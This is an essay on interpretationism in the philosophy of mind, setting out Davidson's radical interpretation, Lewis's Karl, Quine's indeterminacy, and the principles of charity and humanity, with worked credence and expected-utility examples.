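# Attributing beliefs and desires to agents from their actual and possible behaviour

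## The question and the concepts needed to state it

People explain what others do by saying what they believe and want. If a woman picks up an umbrella on her way out, an observer will suppose that she expects rain and wants to stay dry. Interpretationism is a family of views in the philosophy of mind that starts from this practice. On these views, an agent has the beliefs and desires that the correct interpretation of her assigns, and she has them because it assigns them. Frank Ramsey is usually cited as a forerunner. The modern debate owes most to Donald Davidson, who asked how one could interpret a speaker of an unknown language, and to David Lewis, who asked how the physical facts about a person determine what he thinks, wants and means.

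Many different combinations of beliefs and desires could explain why the woman takes the umbrella. Perhaps she is nearly sure of rain and minds it only a little, or thinks rain unlikely but dreads it. She might want to get wet and believe that this particular umbrella will pour water on her, or she might not care about the weather and think that an umbrella makes her look respectable. If we change the belief we attribute to her, some change in the desire will make the same action reasonable again. Philosophers say that we *rationalise* an action when we assign beliefs and desires that make it reasonable, without suggesting that the agent is making excuses. The question is whether everything the agent does and would do, together with all the evidence she receives and the assumption that she is rational, determines a single combination of beliefs and desires.

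### Finding out what someone believes, and what makes it true

A neighbour who wants to know whether the woman expects rain can ask her, or wait to see whether she cancels the picnic. He is looking for evidence. A separate question is what *makes it true* that she expects rain, whether or not anybody finds out. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* attributes the first kind of question to Davidson, who asked what evidence would be enough for an interpreter, and the second to Lewis, who asked how the physical facts determine the facts about attitudes and meanings. The paper also gives a reason not to build an observer's limits into the answer to Lewis's question. Creatures otherwise as much like us as possible might see ultraviolet, as bees do. They would have beliefs about ultraviolet colours, and it would be odd to deny this just because human eyes cannot pick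 those colours out.

Interpretationism is an answer to the question of what makes it true that an agent has particular beliefs and desires. Robert Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, explains it using Karl, Lewis's stock name for the person being interpreted. Karl has a given set of beliefs and desires if and only if the correct interpretation of Karl ascribes that set to him. Anyone can accept this sentence, because it may mean only that an interpretation is correct when it reports the beliefs and desires Karl already has. Interpretationists also claim that Karl has them *because* the correct interpretation ascribes them to him. This would be circular if "correct" meant "true to Karl's beliefs and desires", so interpretationists need an independent account of correctness. Williams examines the proposal that the correct interpretation is the one that rationalises Karl's dispositions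 to choose in the light of his evidence. Later, in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams (2021) proposed that the correct interpretation is whichever one makes the agent most rational. He takes as basic the facts about when evidence justifies a belief and when beliefs and desires justify an action.

An interpretation here is only an assignment of beliefs and desires, and it can be correct even if nobody thinks of it. Some versions do give an interpreter a role. Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, discusses the thesis that a person believes something if and only if an ideal, suitably informed interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief. He finds this thesis in Davidson and Daniel Dennett, and says that Lewis did not hold it. As Byrne points out, the thesis presupposes that the interpreter has beliefs of her own, so it cannot explain what it is to have a belief.

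### Worlds, credences and utilities

Most of the arguments use a few formal notions. A *possible world* is a complete way things could be. A proposition is the set of worlds where it is true, so the proposition that it will rain is the set of worlds where it will rain. Someone who believes outright that it will rain has ruled out every world where it stays dry, and those are her *excluded worlds*.

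Belief usually comes in degrees. A *credence* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly an agent believes a proposition. If there are finitely many worlds, we can assign each one a credence so that they add up to 1. The credence in a proposition is then the sum of the credences of the worlds where it is true. An excluded world is one with zero credence, or so little that it makes no difference. A *utility* is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome.

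Suppose that the woman has not yet looked out of the window, and that only the rain and the state of the sky matter. Her credences might be these:

| | Rain later | Dry later |
|---|---|---|
| Dark sky now | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Clear sky now | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Her credence in rain is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. She then looks out and sees that the sky is dark. Under the standard rule for learning, *conditionalisation*, she drops the worlds where the evidence is false and scales up her credences in the rest proportionally until they sum to 1. Her new credence in a hypothesis H on evidence E is P(H and E) / P(E). For rain, that is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If the sky had been clear, it would have been 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

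What should she do with a credence of 0.6? The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is if she acts that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works the umbrella case with a utility of 10 for ending up dry with nothing to carry, 5 for dry but lugging an umbrella, and 0 for wet:

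- Take it: (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 5) = 5
- Leave it: (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4

A rational agent picks the act with the higher expected utility, so she takes the umbrella. If the sky were clear, taking it would still be worth 5, but leaving it would be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so she would leave it.

An interpreter runs this calculation backwards. He starts with the choice and the evidence, and looks for credences and utilities from which the choice would follow.

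### What the agent would have done

What the woman would do under a clear sky matters even on a morning when the sky is dark. The interpretation on which she only wants to look respectable rationalises her carrying the umbrella today, but it also implies that she would carry it in any weather, when in fact she would leave it at home if the sky were clear. That fact is *counterfactual*, meaning that it concerns circumstances that do not arise. It still belongs in the data, as do facts about what she would choose if she had a raincoat to hand or a taxi at the door.

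Byrne describes a case in which a belief makes no difference to actual behaviour. You are walking alone through a forest and glimpse a rabbit in the long grass. You believe that there is a rabbit ahead, but you have seen plenty of rabbits, so you do not react, and by the end of the walk you have forgotten it. You move exactly as someone who missed the rabbit would. You still had the belief, because it could have affected your behaviour. If you had met a rabbit hunter a moment later, and had been helpful and not fond of rabbits, you would have told him where to look.

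Byrne uses the case to argue against theories that define belief by what an observer would conclude, since no anthropologist in the field knows a vast number of truths about what her subjects would have done. I think the objection succeeds against those theories. It does not apply to Lewis's question, because the facts can determine the answer without anyone gathering them. Byrne himself says that none of his objections counts against the thesis that mental states depend on behavioural dispositions.

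Williams counts Karl's choices and evidence in nearby possibilities among the data. He describes them in terms that already specify what Karl's perceptions and actions are about. For example, Karl *sees that* there is a cube three metres to his left, and he *throws* it at the trumpets. The theory therefore explains how belief and desire get their content from perception and action, but it does not by itself explain how a physical thing comes to have a mind at all. Lewis was more ambitious and wanted to explain that too.

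### A rival that survives

The clear sky broke one tie, but some ties remain however many counterfactual facts we add. On another interpretation, the woman thinks rain improbable but cares a great deal about what happens to her if it comes. Before looking out, she has a credence of 0.1 in rain, compared with 0.4 on the original interpretation, and she treats a dark sky as exactly as good a sign of rain as on the original interpretation. Every outcome in the rain has three times its original utility, and every outcome in the dry has half.

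| | Expects rain | Doubts rain, dreads it |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain, dark sky | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Credence in rain, clear sky | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Utility of carrying the umbrella: rain / dry | 5 / 5 | 15 / 2.5 |
| Utility of going without: rain / dry | 0 / 10 | 0 / 5 |
| Expected utility under a dark sky: take / leave | 5 / 4 | 5 / 4 |
| Expected utility under a clear sky: take / leave | 5 / 8 | 3 / 4.8 |

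On both interpretations she takes the umbrella under a dark sky and leaves it under a clear one. Under the dark sky, her credence in rain on the second interpretation is a third of what it is on the first, but the utilities in the rain are three times as large. Her credence in dry weather is doubled and the utilities there are halved, so each product of credence and utility is unchanged. Under the clear sky every product shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of the acts stays the same. The same holds for any other option whose outcome depends on the rain. A bet on the weather would not distinguish the two interpretations, because on the second a pound won in the rain is worth six times a pound won in dry weather.

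One can rule out the second interpretation by assuming that an outcome has the same utility whatever the weather, so that carrying an umbrella and staying dry is always worth 5. However, staying dry in a downpour is arguably a different outcome from staying dry when there is no rain, and people do value them differently. The assumption may well be a good one, but it does not follow from the woman's behaviour, so it needs a separate argument.

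The same problem arises well beyond the umbrella case. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, regards it as a huge problem for any interpretationism that relies on means-end rationality alone, because once we have one interpretation that makes sense of a person's actions, we can easily change the contents of her beliefs and desires together to get others that make equally good sense of them. Some of the stranger alternatives attribute to Karl, who is at a seesaw with banknotes on the far end, the belief that the universe beyond his neighbourhood is nothing like ours.

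### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

The permitted facts *underdetermine* an interpretation when they fit more than one. The interpretation is *indeterminate* when there is no fact of the matter as to which one is correct. W. V. O. Quine accused Noam Chomsky of confusing the two. Quine had argued that rival translations of a foreign language could fit everything its speakers say and do, and that no fact made one of them right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Chomsky replied that every scientific theory goes beyond its data, yet nobody concludes that there is no fact of the matter about tables and trees. Quine answered that translation has a further problem, because rival translations would still fit even if we settled on one complete physical theory and so had all the physical facts. Since he held that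 the physical facts are all the facts there are, he concluded that no fact makes one translation the right one.

Whether underdetermination brings indeterminacy therefore depends on which facts the competing interpretations fit. If two interpretations fit what the neighbour saw on Tuesday, he simply doesn't know which is correct, and more watching may help him. But two interpretations might also fit all the woman's evidence and all her dispositions to choose. Someone who thinks that beliefs are sentences stored in the brain could then look to neuroscience to decide between them. Interpretationists who think that the woman's evidence and dispositions, along with the demands of rationality, are what *make* an interpretation correct have no further facts to consult. Williams assumes that they must then call it indeterminate which of the remaining interpretations is correct.

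A little indeterminacy is tolerable, and Williams thinks it plausible that our beliefs and desires are somewhat indeterminate anyway. Some of it is harmless. Davidson compared the choice between rival interpretations to the choice between Fahrenheit and centigrade, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. Utilities work this way too. If we double all of the woman's original utilities and add 3, taking the umbrella under the dark sky scores 13 and leaving it scores 11, so taking it is still the better act. Such changes of unit and zero point never alter which act comes out best, but changing the relative spacing between the utilities can. When the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the order of the outcomes but resets their utilities to 8, 4 and 2, taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4.

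One could say the same about the woman who expects rain and the woman who doubts it, and insist that the real fact is the credence and the utility taken together. Splitting them into a belief and a desire would then be a matter of convention, like choosing a temperature scale. But then there would be no fact about whether either woman thinks rain more likely than not. That looks like a difference in what they believe, and most people would say that each woman knows the answer in her own case. When rival interpretations disagree about such content, an interpretationist can accept the indeterminacy, give up rationalised behaviour as the starting point, or conclude that the account of correctness still lacks a constraint. Lewis drew the last conclusion, and much of the literature since has searched for the missing constraint.

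### Two ways for a world to be unexplained

A suitable constraint would often work by excluding worlds, which means specifying which possibilities the interpreter may treat the agent as having set aside. A world can be a candidate for exclusion because it leaves something unexplained, and this can happen in two distinct ways.

Attributing a belief to an agent may leave her conduct unexplained. If the woman took seriously the possibility that a frayed cable had made the umbrella's handle live, her reaching for it would make no sense. If the shock has a utility of −1,000 and the other original figures stay the same, a credence of about one in a thousand is enough to make leaving the umbrella the better choice. She takes it without a thought, so the interpreter concludes that her credence is lower than that. This inference depends on an assumption about her desires, that she minds being electrocuted.

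In this test, the agent must have a *reason*, and a reliable pattern of behaviour does not amount to one. *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. It then reports an objection from Graham Oddie, in which a demon plants a chip in a man's brain and the man turns on a radio within reach whenever he believes he can. He has the disposition, but it is much less clear that he wants the radios on, or that anything he believes gives him a reason to touch them.

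A world may instead leave the agent's *evidence* unexplained. In what philosophers call a bubble world, everything the woman perceives and does is the same as in ours, but there is nothing a few miles further out. She sees dark clouds and hears a forecast on the radio, but no weather system produced the clouds and no studio broadcast the forecast. Her conduct is still perfectly reasonable, since rain in the bubble would wet her and the umbrella keeps it off. The live handle is the opposite case, because a frayed cable is an ordinary thing and a world that contains one can explain all her evidence while making her actions unreasonable. So an interpreter who asks only whether the agent's actions are reasonable can exclude the live handle but not the bubble world.

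## Interpreting a speaker of an unknown language

The neighbour could ask the woman whether she expected rain, but her answer would help him only because he already knew what her words meant. If they did not share a language, he would have to work out what her words meant along with what she believed and wanted. Quine and Davidson both started from a case like this, hoping to learn what meaning is by asking how someone without a dictionary could work out what a speaker's words mean.

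### Quine's field linguist

Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language is entirely unknown to her. A rabbit runs past, and a man says "Gavagai". She guesses he means "Lo, a rabbit", because that is what she would have said. To test her guess, she asks him "Gavagai?" on other occasions, with and without rabbits, and notes whether he assents or dissents. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine thought the man's dispositions to assent and dissent were all the evidence she could have, and all the relevant facts there were.

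A second linguist makes the same observations and translates "Gavagai" as "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Nobody can see a rabbit without seeing undetached parts of it, so this translation fits every assent and dissent equally well. The linguists could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the man says yes, he seems to be talking about whole rabbits, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But the question uses the man's expression for "is the same as", which the linguists also have to translate. The second linguist can translate it as "is part of the same rabbit as", which makes "yes" the right answer on his translation too. Quine concluded that there is no fact about what "gavagai" refers to. Philosophers call this the *inscrutability of reference*.

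It is less clear that the two linguists disagree about what the man believes. In every possible world, there is a rabbit in front of him exactly when there are undetached rabbit parts in front of him. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, "there is a rabbit" and "there are undetached rabbit parts" express the same proposition, so both linguists attribute the same belief to him. To find a difference, one has to think of beliefs as having parts that correspond to words.

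The argument that Quine defended against Chomsky concerns whole sentences. Suppose two linguists accept the same scientific theory, A, and match all of the native's observation sentences to their own in the same way. One interprets the native's more theoretical sentences as expressing A, and the other as expressing B, a strange theory with the same observable consequences. Both translations fit the native's assents and dissents, yet the same native sentence might be true on one and false on the other, so here the linguists do attribute different beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Kirk objected that the argument works only if there are no facts about translation beyond how the observation sentences match, which is what Quine needed to show.

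### Kurt and the rain

Davidson's speaker is Kurt, who says "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. His interpreter knows no German and nothing in detail about what Kurt believes or wants. She is not looking for an English sentence to pair with Kurt's, as Quine's linguist was. She wants to state the conditions under which Kurt's sentence is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* goes through the procedure with "Gavagai", and for Kurt it runs like this:

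1. Kurt is a German speaker, he holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, and it is raining near him at noon on Saturday.
2. Any German speaker holds "Es regnet" true at a given time if and only if it is raining near that speaker at that time.
3. "Es regnet" is true when a German speaker utters it at a given time if and only if it is raining near that speaker at that time.

The first statement is evidence. *Holding true* is an attitude to a sentence, and the interpreter can often detect it without knowing what the sentence means, for example when Kurt sincerely asserts it. Davidson therefore allowed the interpreter more evidence than Quine's bare assents and dissents, but he did not assume that she could identify any particular belief.

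The second statement generalises over speakers and times, so she needs many observations to support it, including observations of people who refuse to say "Es regnet" on dry days. The statement should also support conclusions about what Kurt would have held true had the weather been different, because she could learn nothing about what his words mean from a mere coincidence between them and rain.

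The step to the third statement is harder. Kurt holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes. Suppose "Es regnet" meant that it was snowing, and Kurt mistook rain for snow and snow for rain. He would hold the sentence true on rainy days, just as he does now. The interpreter could work out what he meant if she knew what he believed, or vice versa, but she knows neither. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argued that she must therefore work out both at once.

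An interpreter needs to know what Kurt believes to work out what his words mean, and vice versa. Davidson broke this circle with the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that Kurt's beliefs are mostly consistent with one another, and that he mostly believes what she would believe in his place. If Kurt says "Es regnet" while standing in the rain, she assumes he believes it is raining, as she would, and infers that this is what the sentence means. Davidson thought that if she found no consistency in Kurt's behaviour, there would be no beliefs or meanings for her to discover, so he did not regard the principle as a kindness to Kurt or a guess about how clever he is.

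The interpreter cannot go through German one sentence at a time, because there are infinitely many sentences. She needs a finite theory that implies a truth condition for each one. Davidson borrowed the form of this theory from the logician Alfred Tarski. One axiom might be that "Schnee" refers to snow, and another that "ist weiß" is true of white things. Together they imply that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, shows how axioms for words reduce the number needed. A language with ten names, ten one-place predicates, "not" and "and" has a hundred simple sentences. Someone who learned each simple sentence separately would need 102 axioms, while someone who learned the words would need 22. The person who learned the words would also understand ten new simple sentences after learning one new name, much as real speakers do.

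Because sentences share words, the theory can also be tested. "Schnee ist weiß" and "grass is green" are both true, so it is correct, though useless, to say that the German sentence is true if and only if grass is green. But if an interpreter derived this by taking "Schnee" to refer to grass, her theory would conflict with Kurt's pointing at snow and saying "Das ist Schnee". She has to judge the theory by how well all its consequences fit all the sentences that people hold true.

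### Charity and humanity

Richard Grandy argued in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973) that an interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires whose relations to one another and to the world are as similar to ours as possible. He called this the *principle of humanity*, and he rejected the simplest form of charity, which is to make as many of the speaker's beliefs true as possible. Since people in certain situations make predictable mistakes, an interpreter should sometimes prefer to attribute a false belief that she can explain over a true one that she cannot.

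In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man at the party with a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden and Paul does not know he exists. If we only wanted to attribute a true belief to Paul, we would take him to be thinking of the man in the garden. But it is much more plausible that he has a false belief about the man he can see.

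The two rules can also disagree about what a word means. Suppose Kurt is indoors and a neighbour's hose sometimes sprays his window. On ten such days he sees the drops and holds "Es regnet" true. On the eleventh he looks out, sees the hose, and holds the sentence false, though the water is still falling. On ordinary rainy and dry days he uses it as other Germans do. The interpreter could take "Es regnet" to mean either that it is raining or that water is falling outside.

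| | "It is raining" | "Water is falling outside" |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days when Kurt sees only the drops | Ten false beliefs | Ten true beliefs |
| One day when Kurt sees the hose | One true belief | One false belief |

Counting true beliefs favours "water is falling outside" by ten to one. But on that interpretation, Kurt denies that water is falling while he watches it fall, and nothing about his situation explains the error. If the sentence means that it is raining, anyone behind that window could have made his ten mistakes, and he stops making them when he sees the hose. The principle of humanity therefore favours "it is raining". This is surely the right answer, since it would be strange if the meaning of Kurt's words depended on how often his neighbour watered the garden.

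Davidson would probably have agreed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he sometimes wrote of maximising agreement between speaker and interpreter, but calls this misleading, since his interpreter should attribute a false belief when what she knows about the speaker makes that more reasonable. In a 1980 essay reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson gives agreement about what is openly observable more weight than agreement about what is hidden or badly observed. Kurt's mistakes about the source of the drops therefore count less against an interpretation than a mistake about the water in front of him would. Grandy's objection thus applies mainly to the version of charity that counts true beliefs. Davidson's version is less precise, because, as he admits, it is hard to state exact rules for where agreement matters most.

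### Starting from preferences between sentences

If the interpreter knows only which sentences Kurt holds true, she learns little about how strongly he believes them and nothing directly about what he wants. Decision theory deals with credences and utilities, but it usually assumes that we know which options the agent is choosing between. Davidson thought the interpreter was not entitled to assume this. Suppose we offer Kurt a bet that pays him if it rains. We learn nothing from his accepting it unless we know he understands it as a bet on rain.

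He therefore proposed a unified theory of belief, desire and meaning. Its only evidence is an agent's preferences about which of two sentences is true. Kurt might prefer "Die Sonne scheint" to be true rather than "Es regnet". The interpreter can record this preference without knowing that the first sentence is about sunshine and the second about rain. She might discover such a preference by letting him choose which of two sentences someone will make true, or by watching which outcome he works to bring about after putting it into words.

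Davidson combined this evidence with a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which both credences and utilities attach to propositions, and applied the theory to sentences that the interpreter does not yet understand. She can start with the logical words. Suppose she suspects that a German expression means "not". In Jeffrey's theory, the utility of a sentence that is bound to be true is the average of the utilities of any sentence and its negation, weighted by the agent's credence in each. So if Kurt would rather have "Es regnet" false than true, he should rank a trivially true sentence between "Es regnet" and its negation. If his rankings regularly violate this pattern when she reads the expression as "not", she has mistranslated it or his preferences are incoherent. Davidson's own construction uses a single connective meaning "not both", from which "not", "and" and "or" can be built.

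Once she understands how the sentences combine, she can use the pattern of Kurt's preferences to estimate his credence in each sentence and the utility he gives to its truth, up to the choice of scale that Jeffrey's theory leaves open. She might then know that Kurt has a credence of 0.9 in "Es regnet" without knowing what it means. To find out, she can watch what changes that credence. If it rises when rain starts near him and falls when the rain stops, she has evidence that the sentence is about rain. Sentences further from observation get their meaning partly from their evidential connections. If learning that "Es regnet" is true makes Kurt much more confident of another sentence, that sentence may be about something rain causes, such as wet streets.

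This improves on the original procedure, because Kurt no longer has to hold a sentence simply true or not true, and the interpreter can work out his desires from the same evidence as his beliefs. But it requires Kurt to be more coherent than most people are, with stable preferences over a vast range of sentences. Davidson replied that any measurement needs some such assumption. When we measure lengths, we assume that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. He also admitted that interpretation differs from physics, because people do not agree on the standards of rationality outside logic and decision theory, and an interpreter can compare her standards with anyone else's only by using her own.

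The unified theory still needs charity. The rise in Kurt's credence when it rains shows what he means only if he responds to rain roughly as his interpreter would. His preferences, like his holdings-true, attach to whole sentences, so the interpreter cannot use them to choose between two interpretations that give every whole sentence the same truth condition.

### The same truths with different references

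Such interpretations are easy to construct. Suppose Anna, Bruno and Clara are sitting at a round table. Bruno is on Anna's left, Clara is on Bruno's left, and Anna is on Clara's left. Anna is asleep and the other two are awake. Bruno can see Clara, but nobody else can see anyone. Kurt talks about them, using their names and the verbs "schläft" (is asleep) and "sieht" (sees).

On an ordinary theory, each name refers to its usual bearer, so "Anna" refers to Anna. On a twisted theory, each name refers to the person on the left of its usual bearer, so "Anna" refers to Bruno, "Bruno" to Clara and "Clara" to Anna. If we changed only the names, "Anna schläft" would be true when Bruno was asleep, and Kurt's use of the sentence would soon show that we were wrong. So we change the verbs to compensate. On the twisted theory, "schläft" is true of a person whose neighbour on the right is asleep, and "sieht"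 is true of two people if the first person's neighbour on the right sees the second person's neighbour on the right.

| Sentence | Ordinary truth condition | Twisted truth condition | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna schläft | Anna is asleep | Bruno's right-hand neighbour is asleep | True |
| Bruno schläft | Bruno is asleep | Clara's right-hand neighbour is asleep | False |
| Clara schläft | Clara is asleep | Anna's right-hand neighbour is asleep | False |
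| Bruno sieht Clara | Bruno sees Clara | Clara's right-hand neighbour sees Anna's right-hand neighbour | True |
| Jemand schläft (someone is asleep) | Someone is asleep | Someone's right-hand neighbour is asleep | True |

Bruno's right-hand neighbour is Anna, so the twisted condition for "Anna schläft" still requires Anna to be asleep. The shift to the left in the name and the shift to the right in the verb cancel out in every sentence we can build from this vocabulary, including sentences with "not", "and" and "everyone". They would still cancel if Anna woke up and Bruno fell asleep. In Williams's general recipe, we pick any *permutation*, a rule that takes each thing to one thing so that everything is reached exactly once. We let every name refer to whatever the rule gives for its usual bearer, and adjust every predicate to match. Since we can choose any permutation, we can make a name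 refer to anything.

Counterfactual facts do exclude the version with the table. If the three of them got up and went home, nobody would be on Anna's left and "Anna" would refer to nothing, yet Kurt would still hold "Anna schläft" true when she was asleep. But Williams points out that a different rule avoids this problem. Let "Anna" refer to the set whose only member is Anna, and let "schläft" be true of a set if its only member is asleep. The set exists in exactly the worlds where Anna does, so the sentence is true in the same worlds under this rule as under the ordinary interpretation.

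One could also require a theory to deliver the condition "Anna is asleep" itself, rather than something equivalent to it. Williams replies that the same problem then arises for the interpreter's evidence. She has observed that Kurt holds "Anna schläft" true when Anna is asleep, but she has also observed that he holds it true when the only member of a certain set is asleep. She needs a reason to use the ordinary description of her evidence rather than the odd one. Yet if she accepts any theory whose results are equivalent to the right ones, she could then say that "Anna schläft" is true if and only if Anna is asleep and everything is identical to itself, which is correct but not what the sentence means. *Permutations and Foster Problems* argues that the principle Davidson needs for his permutation argument brings back this kind of difficulty for his theory of meaning.

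Another response is to choose the simplest theory that fits the evidence. The ordinary axioms are shorter, but only because English has a short word for being asleep and none for being a set whose only member is asleep. An interpreter whose language had such a word could state the twisted theory just as briefly. Lewis addressed this problem by measuring simplicity in a privileged vocabulary of natural properties, but Davidson did not adopt this approach.

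*Radical interpretation and the permutation principle* (1996) questions the assumption that a permuted theory fits all the evidence whenever the original does. A theory of truth is part of a larger theory of behaviour, and a change that makes no difference to the truth of sentences might still make the larger theory worse at explaining what people do. This worry is reasonable, but an objector has to show where the explanation gets worse. Suppose Kurt shouts "Anna schläft!" to quiet a noisy visitor. The permuted theory gives the sentence the same truth condition as the original, so we can still explain the shout by his belief that the condition holds and his wish not to wake her. A theory that explained his actions by his relations to particular people, rather than by the truth conditions of his sentences, might do better. Davidson thought that reference had no such independent role and called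 it "a theoretical construct, whose function is exhausted in stating the truth-conditions for sentences" (quoted by Williams).

### Fahrenheit and centigrade

Davidson accepted the permutations but thought they were harmless. He thought rival theories of reference, like temperature scales, describe the same facts in different ways, and that an interpreter may use any one of them as long as she sticks to it. Unlike Quine, he did not conclude that there are no facts about meaning.

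In one of his own examples, "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, which is a patch of sea, and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true for the same reason as before. The example fits the comparison with temperature scales quite well, because we can convert one theory to the other by moving each referent 100 miles, just as we convert centigrade to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. Every sentence keeps its truth condition, so if propositions are sets of worlds, what Kurt believes when he holds a sentence true also stays the same. Two names refer to the same thing in one theory exactly when they do in the other, since the rule never moves two different places to the same place.

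But the conversion does not preserve any particular reference. On this comparison, the reference of "Rome" corresponds to the number on the thermometer, not to the temperature. That is fine if reference only helps to state truth conditions. Many philosophers think instead that a name refers to a particular city because of its causal history with that city, and they will say that the theory on which "Rome" refers to the sea is wrong. The comparison with thermometers illustrates Davidson's view of reference but gives these opponents no reason to accept that view.

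The view is also hard to state without apparent contradiction. We can say that water freezes at both 32 degrees and 0 degrees because the numbers belong to different scales, but saying that "Rome" refers both to a city and to a patch of sea looks like a contradiction. Davidson answered that reference is relative to a language, and that what we call English is really many languages, in some of which "Rome" refers to the city and in others to the sea. Williams asks what could make the word refer differently in these languages when everything about the speakers and their surroundings is the same. He suggests that Davidson would have done better to say that an interpreter may *use* either theory, and drop the claim that either is true, since contradictory theories can both be useful, just as contradictory bedtime stories can both send a child to sleep.

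The comparison with temperature scales fits less well in another case that Davidson treated in the same way. Suppose a woman calls emeralds "blue". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her interpreter can take her to mean green by "blue" and to believe, correctly, that emeralds are green, or take her to mean blue and to believe, wrongly, that emeralds are blue. Davidson thought that no fact settles which interpretation is right. However, the two interpretations give her sentence different truth conditions. "That emerald is blue" is true on the first and false on the second, whereas changing from Fahrenheit to centigrade never makes a correct reading incorrect. The beliefs that the interpretations attribute to her also rule out different possible worlds.

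A speaker's behaviour may also settle more than Davidson allowed. Suppose a speaker who calls emeralds "blue" is asked to bring thread to match an emerald she has seen but cannot see now. If she passes over the blue thread and picks the green, an interpreter who thinks she believes emeralds are blue has to add that she is wrong about the thread as well. If she then sorts leaves, limes and traffic lights exactly as he does, he has to add a new error each time. The principles of charity and humanity both favour the conclusion that she uses the word "blue" differently.

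## Interpreting a person from the physical facts

Davidson's interpreter begins with people's attitudes of holding a sentence true or preferring one sentence to another. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) wanted to start instead with facts that one could state without mentioning minds or meanings. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a person, Karl, and nothing else, and he asked how those facts could determine what Karl thinks, wants and means.

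The physical facts include every movement of Karl's body, the light and sound it absorbs, the mass and charge of each particle in it, and its whole history. They also include causal and counterfactual facts, such as how his legs would move if different light reached his eyes. Lewis called all this P, and wanted to get from it to three other things:

- Ao is Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them in our language. For example, he believes that snow is white.
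- Ak is Karl's beliefs and desires as he would express them in his own language. Lewis has him speak a kind of Pig Latin, so he might express the same belief as "Ownsnay isyay itewhay".
- M is what Karl's sentences mean. It consists mainly of their truth conditions, along with a grammar that builds them up from the meanings of words.

Ao and Ak are separate because we might know that Karl believes snow is white without knowing which of his sentences expresses this, or know that he believes some sentence without knowing what it means.

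Nobody could collect all the facts in P. Lewis sometimes wrote of a "mighty knower" who deduces the rest from P, but only to dramatise his question. The question presupposes that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believed, desired or meant. This still allows for indeterminacy, because if the physical facts leave two interpretations open for one Karl, they leave the same two open for his duplicate.

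### Six principles and a lion

Lewis thought that our common-sense theory of persons connects facts about particles to facts about beliefs. This theory covers how beliefs, desires and meanings normally relate to one another and to what people perceive and do. States count as someone's beliefs and desires only if they more or less conform to it. The claim that nearly every human being has such states is therefore empirical, though Lewis thought it extremely well confirmed. He excluded specialist science from this theory because belief and desire are everyone's concepts, and defining them by new discoveries would change the subject. He accepted decision theory because, without its frills, it only organises platitudes about choice.

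He drew six principles from this theory:

| Principle | What it connects | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | P and Ao | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given the life he has led |
| Rationalisation | P and Ao | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his behaviour |
| Truthfulness | Ao and M | Karl's attitudes to speech fit a convention of speaking truly in his language |
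| Generativity | M alone | A finite and fairly simple set of rules yields the truth conditions |
| Manifestation | P and Ak | Karl is normally disposed to utter sentences that he strongly believes |
| Triangle | Ao, Ak and M | Karl's attitudes are the same whether we express them in his language or ours |

One of Lewis's examples of Karl's speech is "Ionlay!" Suppose Karl and a friend are walking through a game reserve, some way from their truck. Light from a lion reaches Karl's eyes. He makes the sound "Ionlay!" and his legs carry him quickly to the truck. His friend, who was looking the other way, runs too.

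Under Charity, we ask what someone with Karl's evidence ought to believe and want. He has good eyesight and has seen lions before, so he ought to believe that a lion is there, and he ought to want to stay alive. Lewis preferred a version of Charity that allows for differences in evidence to a crude version that would give Karl our own beliefs and desires. There must be one *inductive method*, a way of forming beliefs from evidence, that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. There must also be one set of basic values that would produce roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's given his. If a tawny rock had reflected much the same light, we should attribute to Karl the false belief that he saw a lion, since we would have made the same mistake. This is close to Grandy's principle of humanity. Lewis required only a rough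 match because training can change people's methods and values too, and Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

Rationalisation concerns Karl's behaviour, which Lewis described in physical terms. We may say that Karl's legs move, but not yet that he is escaping, because that would already attribute a purpose to him. The movement he chose must have the highest expected utility of those he could have made. Suppose we give him a credence of 0.9 that a lion is near, and utilities of −100 for walking on with a lion near, −10 for running from a lion, −1 for running for no reason, and 0 for walking on in safety.

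- Run: (0.9 × −10) + (0.1 × −1) = −9.1
- Walk on: (0.9 × −100) + (0.1 × 0) = −90

Running is clearly the better option. But it would also be the better option if Karl thought someone was about to steal the truck and he hated the idea of walking home, so Rationalisation permits both interpretations. Charity favours the lion interpretation, because Karl has seen a lion but no sign of a thief.

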